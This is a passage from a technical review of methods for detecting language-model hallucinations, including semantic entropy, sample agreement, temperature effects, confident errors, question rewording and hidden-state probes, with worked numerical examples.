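The best-known measure of this type is semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested it on a larger scale in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times with random sampling. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers at a temperature of 1.
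2. A second language model sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each one implies the other.
3. The software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. It calculates the entropy of the groups:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability of group $c$ for question $x$. A simpler version replaces this probability with the share of samples in the group. It needs no token probabilities and works about as well.

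Suppose we ask a model for the capital of France ten times and get "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "The capital is Paris" twice and "Lyon" once. The entropy of the four wordings is 1.28 nats, which suggests a lot of doubt. If we group the answers by meaning, Paris has a share of 0.9 and Lyon 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats. If all ten answers meant Paris, the entropy would be zero, the lowest possible value.

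The method can group answers incorrectly. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes October 1, 1998. The method put these answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

The team tested six open models on five sets of questions about trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine and mathematics. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790 for separating right answers from wrong ones. Entropy without grouping scored 0.691, and P(True) scored 0.698.

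Farquhar and colleagues designed the method only for confabulations, their term for wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right variant of a protein in one sample and a wrong variant in the next. The researchers explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently, whether from misconceptions in its training data or from systematic failures of reasoning.

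They also argue that confabulations are one of the main kinds of error. Their evidence is that semantic entropy detected errors better than a classifier trained on the model's internal activations, even though such a classifier can in principle detect consistent errors too. This evidence is indirect, because the classifier may have been weak.

### How often unanimous answers are right

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) counted unanimous errors in *When Models Hesitate*. They gave 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and sampled five answers per prompt from each model at a temperature of 0.7. The prompts were 50 grade-school math problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a strict format, such as listing three colors as a JSON array. They took the most common of the five answers as the model's final answer.

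| The five samples | Cases | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| At least one differs | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

Any disagreement was therefore a strong sign of error. Splitting the cases into unanimous and divided ones was enough alone to give an AUROC of 0.76, but 40 of the 101 errors were unanimous.

The share of unanimous errors was higher on ordinary questions than on formatting instructions. For the instructions, Arana and colleagues recorded only whether each sample obeyed, so agreement between samples meant agreement on whether the response was correct. This probably explains why the AUROC was 0.963 on these prompts but 0.680 on math and 0.656 on multiple choice. A unanimous error has the highest possible agreement, so a right answer can at best tie with it. An AUROC of 0.963 therefore allows at most 2 unanimous errors among the 30 that the models made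 on instructions. At least 38 of the other 71 errors, more than half, must then have been unanimous.

Arana and colleagues also tried to repair doubtful answers. Whenever the samples disagreed, they asked the model again and told it to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%, which left 40 of the 520 cases wrong, exactly the number of unanimous errors. Correcting all 61 other errors is a surprisingly good result, but this method couldn't have raised accuracy any further because unanimous errors never triggered a repair.

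### Why a stricter threshold doesn't help

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions ten times each, and 750 of its final answers are right. All ten samples agree on 660 questions, of which the model gets 600 right and 60 wrong. The samples disagree on the other 340, of which it gets 150 right and 190 wrong.

If we accept every answer, 25% are wrong. Requiring more agreement lowers the error rate until we accept only unanimous answers, of which 60 in 660, or 9%, are wrong. We can't lower it further, because ten out of ten is the strictest possible threshold, and both the 60 wrong answers and the 600 right ones meet it. A user who needs an error rate below 5% can't get it from agreement alone. The AUROC doesn't show this limit. It is 0.78 here even if we ignore differences in agreement among the divided questions, which is close to the average that Farquhar and colleagues measured.

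Drawing more samples makes unanimous answers more accurate only if the wrong ones among them have lower probabilities than the right ones. If a model gives an answer with a probability of 0.99, ten samples are unanimous 90% of the time and 100 samples 37% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Errors that survive fifteen samples

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They recorded the model's answer at a temperature of zero, where it always picks the most probable token. If that answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the first answer, and inconsistent otherwise.

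The team counted both types of error in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well several scores could separate each type of error from right answers. They used equal numbers of both types and paired each set with the same number of right answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, and the averages over four models and both question sets:

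| Score | Llama on SciQ, inconsistent errors | Llama on SciQ, self-consistent errors | Average, inconsistent errors | Average, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Of the three scores, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors, but it did slightly worse than chance on self-consistent ones. The other two scores also did worse on self-consistent errors, as did classifiers trained on the models' hidden states, which the section after next discusses.

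### How much of the result the design builds in

Semantic entropy could hardly have done well on these errors, because Tan and colleagues selected them for their agreement. If every sample of a wrong answer means the same thing, its semantic entropy is zero. A right answer can then only tie with it, if its own samples are also unanimous, or look less certain. With ties counting half,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{u}{2}$$

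where $u$ is the share of right answers that are unanimous. An AUROC of 0.46 implies that $u$ is 0.92. The figure therefore tells us how often Llama repeats its right answers, and little about the errors. For Mistral-12B on SciQ the AUROC was only 0.36, probably because its right answers varied more often.

The formula is only approximate for this experiment. Two of the eight AUROCs were slightly above 0.5, so some of the self-consistent errors can't have had the minimum entropy. Tan and colleagues calculated semantic entropy from ten samples, and if these were new draws, a few sets of ten would have included a different answer.

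The way the inconsistent errors were selected also raises semantic entropy's AUROC on them, because each had at least one differing answer among its 15 samples. On an ordinary mixture of errors, the AUROC would lie between the 0.88 for inconsistent errors and the 0.46 for self-consistent ones. If a quarter of the errors were self-consistent, it would be about 0.75 × 0.88 + 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.78.

Token probability and P(True) don't use the samples, so their fall is more informative. Part of the fall in token probability still follows from the selection, because the model draws samples according to its token probabilities, and an answer that comes up 15 times in a row is likely to have a high probability. P(True) comes from a separate question about the finished answer, so it is the better test of whether the model can recognize these errors in some other way. Its average of 0.66 suggests that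 the model can to some extent, but not reliably.

The experiment also doesn't compare unanimous errors with unanimous right answers. Users would need that comparison to judge whether 15 matching answers are likely to be right. Semantic entropy would score exactly 0.5 on it if all the entropies were zero. Token probability might score higher than it does in the table, because most of the right answers with the lowest probabilities would be excluded.

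### The settings decide which errors count

Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends partly on chance. If the model gives a particular wrong answer with probability $p$, all $k$ samples repeat it with probability $p^k$. With $p = 0.9$, this is 59% for five samples, 35% for ten and 21% for 15. Most such errors would therefore be inconsistent under Tan and colleagues' definition, but unanimous with five samples, the number Arana and colleagues drew.

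Temperature matters even more. Suppose the answer is a single token and, at a temperature of 1, the wrong answer has a probability of 0.8 and the right answer 0.2.

| Temperature | Probability of the wrong answer | Chance that 15 samples all repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 86% |

The model and its error are the same in every row, so whether the error counts as self-consistent depends on the settings. Counts from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used similar settings.

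Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of temperature in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* by asking open models each question ten times at each of three temperatures. They called an answer consistent if at least nine of the ten choices matched. According to a longer version of the study, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), the models had to give the letter of their choice first and the software usually stopped them after three tokens, so the results apply to answers without reasoning. The table shows results for four models on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of general-knowledge questions with four options.

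| Model and temperature | Consistently right | Consistently wrong | Inconsistent, most common answer wrong | Accuracy of consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, 0.3 | 41% | 33% | 18% | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek 7B, 1.0 | 24% | 10% | 42% | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, 0.3 | 58% | 22% | 14% | 0.73 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, 1.0 | 43% | 7% | 29% | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 0.3 | 80% | 18% | 1% | 0.81 |
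| Llama 3.3 70B, 1.0 | 78% | 16% | 4% | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, 0.3 | 81% | 15% | 2% | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, 1.0 | 77% | 10% | 7% | 0.88 |

Raising the temperature made consistent answers more reliable, but it also made many correct answers inconsistent. The 8-billion-parameter Llama stopped giving a consistent wrong answer on 15% of the questions and a consistent right answer on another 15%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama kept nearly all of its consistent answers, both wrong and right. When it gave the same answer nine or ten times at the highest temperature, that answer was still wrong about one time in six.

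These figures also qualify the trend with model size. At a temperature of 0.3, the larger Llama made slightly fewer consistent errors than the smaller one (18% against 22%), but at 1.0 it made more than twice as many (16% against 7%). It made far fewer inconsistent errors at both temperatures. The two Llamas differ in version as well as size, so the comparison isn't clean. But it suggests that some of the consistent errors in large models occur on questions where a smaller model's answers would have varied between samples, and that whether larger models make more or fewer of them depends on the temperature.

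A model's consistent answers can be less accurate than its answers overall. On MedQA, a set of five-option medical exam questions, BioMistral-7B answered 34% of the questions consistently at a temperature of 0.7. Only 20% of those answers were right, no better than guessing and worse than its overall accuracy of 33%. Some of the consistent errors on this test may be formatting failures, though. The original Llama 7B answered 20% of the questions consistently at the lowest temperature and got none of them right. Guessing would have got about a fifth of them right, so the software may have counted unreadable output as a repeated answer.

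### Choosing a sampling temperature

If the temperature is too low, the model looks certain about nearly every question, and if it is too high, the samples differ even where the model has a clear favorite. Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) found in *Monte Carlo Temperature* that the best setting depends on both the model and the questions. For Falcon-40B, the AUROC of semantic entropy peaked at a temperature of 0.6 on TriviaQA and 0.3 on a set of math problems. The smaller Falcon-7B did best at 1.0 on TriviaQA. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for stated confidence collected over several samples. AUROC usually rose as the temperature increased from 0.1–0.3 to about 0.7, but the best value varied between question sets, and calibration often stopped improving or got worse above 0.7.

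Cecere and colleagues propose drawing each sample at a different temperature, for example 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0. This scored 3.8% below the best fixed temperature on average across models, question sets and several measures of uncertainty, but finding that best temperature requires labelled answers. A fixed temperature chosen for its average performance on other models and questions scored 5.3% below the best, and a random one 5.9% below. These differences are small, so the exact temperature probably matters less than avoiding the extremes.

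Temperature never changes which token the model ranks first. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) finds that changing the temperature affects how much the answers vary but rarely changes which answer wins the vote. A high temperature can therefore reveal that the model had alternatives to a wrong answer, but it seldom replaces that answer with the right one.

### Models that agree with themselves more

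More agreement among a model's samples doesn't always come with more accuracy. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family using 265,000 samples collected by 53 participants in a graduate course. Each participant asked every assigned question 50 times at a temperature of 1. The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options.

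On GPQA, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's samples gave its most common answer to a question, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. But GPT-4.1's most common answer was right only 48% of the time, compared with 52% for mini. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed. The answers they agreed on were right 52% of the time, only four percentage points above the model's accuracy across all questions.

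These models are more than a year old, and the participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model version. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a known version of each model and again found more agreement among GPT-4.1's answers, at equal accuracy. A small test of three newer Claude models showed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7's answers agreed across samples more than Claude Sonnet 4.6's did, but its high-agreement answers were wrong more often (36% against 20%).

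Part of the agreement reflected an option's position rather than its content. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions and drew 50 new samples for each order. GPT-4.1 mini chose the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 did so for 56%. Both models avoided option D whatever it contained. So a model can repeat an answer across samples but change it when the options are reordered.

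Writing out reasoning before answering may be another source of repeated errors. Tan and colleagues had called for controlled experiments on the causes, and Althoubi (2026) ran one in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Qwen3 models can answer with or without written reasoning while using the same weights, so nothing else about the model changes. Althoubi drew eight answers to each question at a temperature of 0.6 and calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question match:

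$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers to the question and $n_a$ is the number of those that give the answer $a$. If five of the eight samples are wrong, three giving 12 and two giving 14, then $C = (3 \times 2 + 2 \times 1)/(5 \times 4) = 0.4$.

Reasoning raised the average $C$ in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five question sets. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on competition mathematics and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. The models also made fewer errors when they reasoned, so the errors that remained came from different and perhaps harder questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on questions that each model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. Reasoning still raised the average in all nine comparisons that had enough of these questions.

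Faulty answer keys may explain some of these repeated errors. If the official answer is wrong, a model that reasons well will keep giving the right answer, and the grader will mark it wrong every time. Ding suspects that a minority of the GPQA questions have wrong official answers.

Agreement was still a useful score for reasoning models, even though when one sample was wrong, the others were more likely to repeat its answer. On competition mathematics, the AUROC of agreement for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without. On the other sets it was 0.81 and 0.87. Reasoning models also gave fewer wrong answers. Averaged over the ten comparisons, fewer than half the samples were right on 14% of questions with reasoning and 37% without.

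### What carries over to dropout

Like semantic entropy, dropout variance can't reveal an error that every run shares. If we selected only errors for which every dropout pass gave the same output, the AUROC of dropout variance could not exceed 0.5 either.

But the errors that stay stable under dropout need not be the ones that stay stable under sampling. Ordinary sampling draws repeatedly from one set of output probabilities, while dropout changes the probabilities themselves. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each a single token:

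| Probability of the wrong answer | Fifteen ordinary samples | Probabilities across dropout passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 in the full network and in every dropout pass | Usually all agree | Identical |
| 0.99 in the full network, but anywhere from 0.2 to 0.99 with dropout on | Usually all agree | Spread out |
| 0.5 in the full network and in every dropout pass | Almost certainly divided | Identical |

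In the second row, dropout could reveal a self-consistent error that resampling misses. In the third row, resampling reveals uncertainty that dropout misses, because the probabilities are equally spread out in every dropout pass. Drawing a sample from each dropout pass would reveal the uncertainty in both rows, but would still miss the error in the first row.

It is not known how often real errors belong in the second row. Tan and colleagues did not test dropout, and no published study seems to have measured dropout variance on self-consistent errors. The closest evidence comes from noise-injection experiments by Liu and colleagues, who gave Llama 2-7B the same grade-school math problems in two tests. In one, they added noise and always took the most probable token. In the other, they sampled at a temperature of 0.5 without noise. For each problem, they calculated the entropy of ten answers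 from each test.

The two entropies had a correlation of 0.58, so problems with unstable answers in one test tended to have them in the other, but with many exceptions. Combining noise and sampling raised AUROC from 0.716 to 0.761. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two disturbances reveal partly different uncertainty. The higher AUROC is better evidence for this than the correlation, because an entropy from only ten answers is imprecise and even two rounds of ordinary sampling would not correlate perfectly. They don't report how closely two such rounds would correlate. The test also doesn't show whether the improvement came from wrong answers that the model had repeated in every sample without noise.

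A direct test of dropout would start with questions on which all the ordinary samples agree, some rightly and some wrongly, and check whether dropout changes the wrong answers more than the right ones. The test needs both kinds of question because the higher temperature in Pinhanez and colleagues' study made samples disagree on some of the wrong answers, but on just as many of the right ones.

The result would probably depend on the source of the error. If the training text repeats a misconception, the model may have learned it as firmly as a fact, and the dropout passes would agree on it, just as the one-layer network's passes agreed on the faulty thermometer's reading. If the wrong answer depends on a few units that outweigh the rest, randomly removing those units could change it.

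## Confident errors on facts the model knows

A model can repeat a wrong answer because it learned something false. It can also get a question wrong that it answers correctly when the surrounding text changes, and a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain that error. Two related studies try to separate these cases. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it seems to know the right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) then sorted errors by knowledge and certainty and tried many more prompts.

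A different prompt may be enough to correct the error if the model has the fact, but a model that lacks the fact needs to look it up or learn it.

### From a right answer to a wrong one

Both studies use the same test of knowledge. The prompt contains three solved examples and a question from TriviaQA or Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The model answers six times, once by choosing the most probable token at each step and five times at a temperature of 0.5. It counts as knowing the fact if all six answers match the answer key, and as ignorant if none do. In *HACK*, the Mistral, Llama and Gemma base models knew about two thirds of the TriviaQA answers and a third of the Natural Questions answers. The researchers set aside the 3–5% of questions that got a mix of matching and non-matching answers.

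Next, the researchers put new text before each known question. In one prompt, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, a student called Bob needs only 50% to pass a hard test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. *HACK* added instructions to be truthful, a range of personas, and ordinary requests for help. With these prompts, the three base models gave wrong answers to 4–6% of the known questions from TriviaQA and 7–14% of those from Natural Questions.

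Llama could answer wrongly even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In the knowledge test, it correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate. The new prompts also contained one solved example instead of three, so the added text may not be the only cause.

The clearest case in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* is a question about which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B passed the knowledge test with the correct answer, "hydrogen chloride". After the child's request for help, it answered "hydrogen gas" with a probability of 0.98.

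### What counts as high certainty

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token of the answer, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and semantic entropy, which is low when sampled answers share a meaning. For each measure they needed a cut-off between certain and uncertain. They chose the threshold $t$ that minimizes

$$\#\{\text{wrong answers with certainty above } t\} + \#\{\text{right answers with certainty below } t\}$$

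They calculated the threshold on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Using the natural ratio, with many times more right answers than wrong ones, would have lowered the threshold and made more errors count as certain.

In *HACK*, 9% to 43% of the errors on known facts were above the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. These are the shares for three of the models, averaged over seven groups of prompts:

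| Certainty measure | Questions | Mistral | Mistral, chat version | Gemma, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | TriviaQA | 18% | 22% | 25% |
| First-token probability | Natural Questions | 40% | 29% | 29% |
| Gap to the runner-up | TriviaQA | 18% | 22% | 23% |
| Gap to the runner-up | Natural Questions | 42% | 27% | 29% |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 11% | 23% | 21% |
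| Semantic entropy | Natural Questions | 20% | 31% | 24% |

These percentages are shares of the errors, not of all answers. With the child's prompt, Mistral made 691 errors on about 19,600 known TriviaQA questions, and about 20% of those errors had a first-token probability above the threshold. That is roughly 140 errors, or 0.7% of all answers.

"High certainty" is also relative to each model. The threshold in that case was only 0.5, and one published example of a certain error, from Gemma, has a probability of 0.31. Chat versions are more certain in absolute terms. About 20% of Mistral's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of its chat version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma was as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter one, or slightly more so.

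If a measure separates right answers from wrong ones imperfectly, some errors will exceed the threshold. Suppose the certainties of right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width, 1.5 standard deviations apart. The best threshold is midway between their centers, 23% of the errors are above it, and the AUROC is 0.86. One would therefore expect a share of 9–43% from ordinary measures of varying quality, and it doesn't prove that errors made with high certainty are a special kind.

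### Are the certain errors just noise?

To check this, Simhi and colleagues listed the questions that produced high-certainty errors under the child's prompt and under the Bob prompt, then divided the number of questions on both lists by the number on at least one. They repeated the calculation for 10,000 random selections of the same number of errors. The table shows the results on Natural Questions, with certainty measured by first-token probability. The last column gives the same ratio for the errors with the lowest certainty.

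| Model | Random errors | Certain errors | Least certain errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4% | 21% | 18% |
| Mistral | 13% | 35% | 29% |
| Gemma | 6% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama, chat version | 7% | 18% | 10% |
| Mistral, chat version | 11% | 31% | 16% |
| Gemma, chat version | 8% | 32% | 19% |

The high-certainty errors overlap far more than chance predicts, and *HACK* found the same across its seven groups of prompts. But in the base models, the lowest-certainty errors overlap almost as much. A model's certainty in an error, whether high or low, seems to depend largely on the question. The overlap therefore rules out pure noise, but it is weaker evidence that high-certainty errors form a distinct group, except perhaps in the chat versions.

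The overlap also shows how many certain errors disappear when the prompt changes. If the two lists are equally long, an overlap of 35% means that about half of the certain errors under one prompt are also certain errors under the other, and an overlap of 18% means that about three in ten are. For the rest, the model answered correctly or was less certain under the other prompt.

### How existing remedies did

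*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* tested three methods that withhold low-certainty answers. All three let a substantial share of the errors through, and the one that counted distinct sampled answers did worst. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues measured what share of the certain errors each method caught. Prompting the model to reflect on its answer caught the fewest, and methods based on certainty caught somewhat more. Classifiers that read the model's hidden states did better than both, and training them on extra examples of certain errors added 1–5 percentage points.

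As with self-consistent errors, the certainty methods fail here partly because of how the errors were selected. The poor result for reflection prompts is more informative, because those prompts don't use the certainty measures.

### Does a right answer show knowledge?

Six right answers are weaker evidence of knowledge than they seem. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the right answer has a probability of two thirds and a single wrong answer has a probability of one third. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the right answer's probability to 0.8, so all five samples are right about a third of the time. A model that never learned Greenland's national animal could also consistently answer "polar bear", because it is a natural guess.

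The result of the knowledge test also depends on the prompt. When Simhi and colleagues removed the solved examples, only about 80% of the questions kept their classification. Other changes, such as a higher temperature or more samples, had much less effect.

The researchers looked for independent support by steering the model's hidden states from wrong answers toward right ones. Steering adds no facts, so it should mainly correct errors on facts the model already knows. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of the errors on known facts and 5–7% of those on unknown ones. Most errors on known facts remained, however, and the difference might only mean that, for known facts, the right answer was already almost as likely as the wrong one.

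Some answers counted as errors are correct. Two of the six examples of certain errors printed in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* look right. One model answered that the number of different species in an area is called "species richness", which is the correct term, but the answer key had "biodiversity". Another named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*, a part she played in the 2018 remake, but the key had June Lockhart, from the 1960s series. As with repeated errors, faulty keys probably account for a larger share of certain errors than of others. The researchers did remove 10–45% of the apparent errors with filters for synonyms and similar problems. In a manual check of 40 errors for *HACK*, they found only one that was essentially correct.

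Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, measure only whether an answer stays the same when the prompt changes, and avoid claims about knowledge. They point out that facts can be hard to extract from a model, but also that a suitable prompt can make it produce almost any statement, true or false. Simhi's results also seem safer to read in terms of prompts than knowledge, since the model can produce the right answer but which answer it gives depends on the prompt.

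### Which errors survive rewording

The child and Bob prompts leave the question itself unchanged. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions, rewording each question in up to 30 ways and also varying the instructions and sampling settings. With ten paraphrases, 62% of the wrong answers became right under at least one variation, 36% stayed wrong every time, and in the other 2% of cases the model was never right but expressed doubt at least once. The paraphrases didn't seem to give the answer away, since on average they didn't make the correct answer more probable.

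One right answer in many attempts is a generous standard for saying that a model knows a fact. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right on each paraphrase would get at least one right answer in ten independent attempts 65% of the time. On the recovered questions, the median share of paraphrases that produced the right answer was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. It is more accurate to say that the models can sometimes produce many of these answers than that they know them.

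Kim and colleagues call an error confident if the model expresses no doubt in words, which is a much looser test than a probability threshold. Much of the apparent confidence came from prompts that asked only for an answer. When the researchers added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", the share of errors where the model was never right and never expressed doubt fell from 36% to 4%.

The distinction between recoverable and persistent errors predicted which ones could be corrected. Seven uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged, but only 4% of the persistent ones. The methods used only the original question, so they didn't benefit from the paraphrases used to sort the errors.

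The number of errors that persist when the prompt changes also depends on the subject. Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 older open models on multiple-choice questions, mostly by shuffling the answer options or the solved examples. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct were both about 35% accurate, but Llama 2 changed its answer on 60% of the questions across prompt versions and Llama 3 on only 31%. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, most errors stayed the same, as one would expect if the models had learned the misconceptions from their training text.

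### Rewording the question to measure uncertainty

Repeating a prompt can't reveal how the answer depends on the wording. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and let $w$ be the wording. The total variance has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}_w\bigl[\text{Var}(Y \mid w)\bigr] + \text{Var}_w\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid w]\bigr)$$

The total variance in whether an answer is right is the average variance within one wording of the question plus the variance between wordings. Suppose half of the possible wordings give the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the other half give it 0.90. The variance within wordings averages 0.05, and the variance between them is 0.19. A user who repeats one wording from the first half sees a variance of only 0.02, and ten samples will contain no right answer 82% of the time. If each sample uses a new random wording, this happens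 0.2% of the time.

Dropout doesn't sample the other wordings either when every pass receives the same prompt.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested whether rewording a question gives a better measure of uncertainty for the same number of samples. They compared 12 answers to one wording with two answers to each of six wordings, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the AUROC.

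| Model | Questions | One wording | Six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |

Rewording helped the chat models but hardly changed the results for the base model. Cox and colleagues suggest that post-training makes a model's answers depend more on the exact wording. The models are old. The figures also combine all errors, so they don't show whether rewording exposed the self-consistent ones.

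The hydrochloric acid question shows that changing the prompt can sometimes expose an error that repetition misses. The semantic entropy of Llama's wrong answer was practically zero, so repeating the prompt would not have revealed the error, yet all six answers in the knowledge test had been right. But the researchers selected such cases, and they changed the text around the question, not the question itself. It is still unknown how often rewording a question exposes such errors. None of these five studies used dropout, so they also don't show whether rewording exposes errors that dropout misses.

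Rewording a question is probably more useful for raising doubt about an answer than for finding the right one. If 15% of wordings produce the right answer, ten wordings will produce it at least once 80% of the time, but a majority vote will nearly always choose a different answer.

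## Checking answers with hidden states and other models

If a model repeats a wrong answer in every sample and every dropout pass, comparing those outputs won't reveal the error. It may still be detectable, because the model's hidden states may differ between right and wrong answers, and a second model may not make the same mistake.

### Probes on the answering model

Tan and colleagues trained a small three-layer neural network as a probe to predict from a model's hidden state whether its answer was right. The probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the answer, in whichever layer of the model worked best on validation questions. Training it requires answers already marked right or wrong, so another language model marked each answer by comparing it with the official one.

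On self-consistent errors, which the model repeats in every sample, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.81 across four models and two question sets, compared with 0.66 for P(True), which isn't trained on labelled answers. On errors that varied between samples, the probe's AUROC was 0.91. The hidden states for repeated errors therefore also seem to resemble those for correct answers, but not completely. When the probe was trained on trivia questions and tested on science questions, or the reverse, its AUROC on repeated errors fell to 0.75.

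In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) used logistic regression to combine entropy and a probe's output into a single risk score. The probe uses the hidden state of the prompt, before the model has answered, to estimate the probability that the answer will be right. It can learn which questions the model tends to get wrong, but it can't detect a mistake in a particular answer.

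These are the AUROCs of the two separate signals on TriviaQA:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Neither the probe nor semantic entropy is always better, and the rank correlation between them was only 0.34 to 0.54. Many of Qwen's answers, some right and some wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. The probe gave these answers different risk scores, often higher ones for the wrong answers.

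Such a signal could help in the earlier example, where 60 of 660 unanimous answers were wrong and agreement alone could not get the error rate below 9%. Suppose a probe flags 40 of the 60 wrong answers and 100 of the 600 right ones. Withholding the flagged answers leaves 520, of which 20 are wrong, so the error rate falls to 3.8%.

Phillips and colleagues found such a limit on biomedical questions, where Ministral's error rate with entropy alone stayed above 15% unless the system withheld nearly every answer. Adding the probe lowered this minimum. It also brought the error rate closer to the target when the researchers chose a threshold on one set of questions and applied it to another. The main exception was on medical exam questions, the hardest of the three sets, where adding the probe to semantic entropy didn't reliably help meet the target. The combined results may be slightly too good,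 because the researchers trained the logistic regression on the probe's scores for the same questions they had used to train the probe.

### Scores before the softmax

The softmax keeps only the differences between logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as logits of 2, 1 and 0. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Semantic Energy* that the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards, is informative, because earlier studies had found higher logits for inputs that resemble the training data than for unfamiliar ones.

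Their method samples $n$ answers and groups them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. The uncertainty of an answer in group $C$ is

$$U = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in C}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z_{i,t}$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$ and $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of its $t$-th token. Lower values mean more certainty. If five samples all agree and their average logit is 20, $U$ is −20. If only three of the five agree, it is −12. If all five agree but their average logit is 15, it is −15, whereas semantic entropy would be zero in both unanimous cases.

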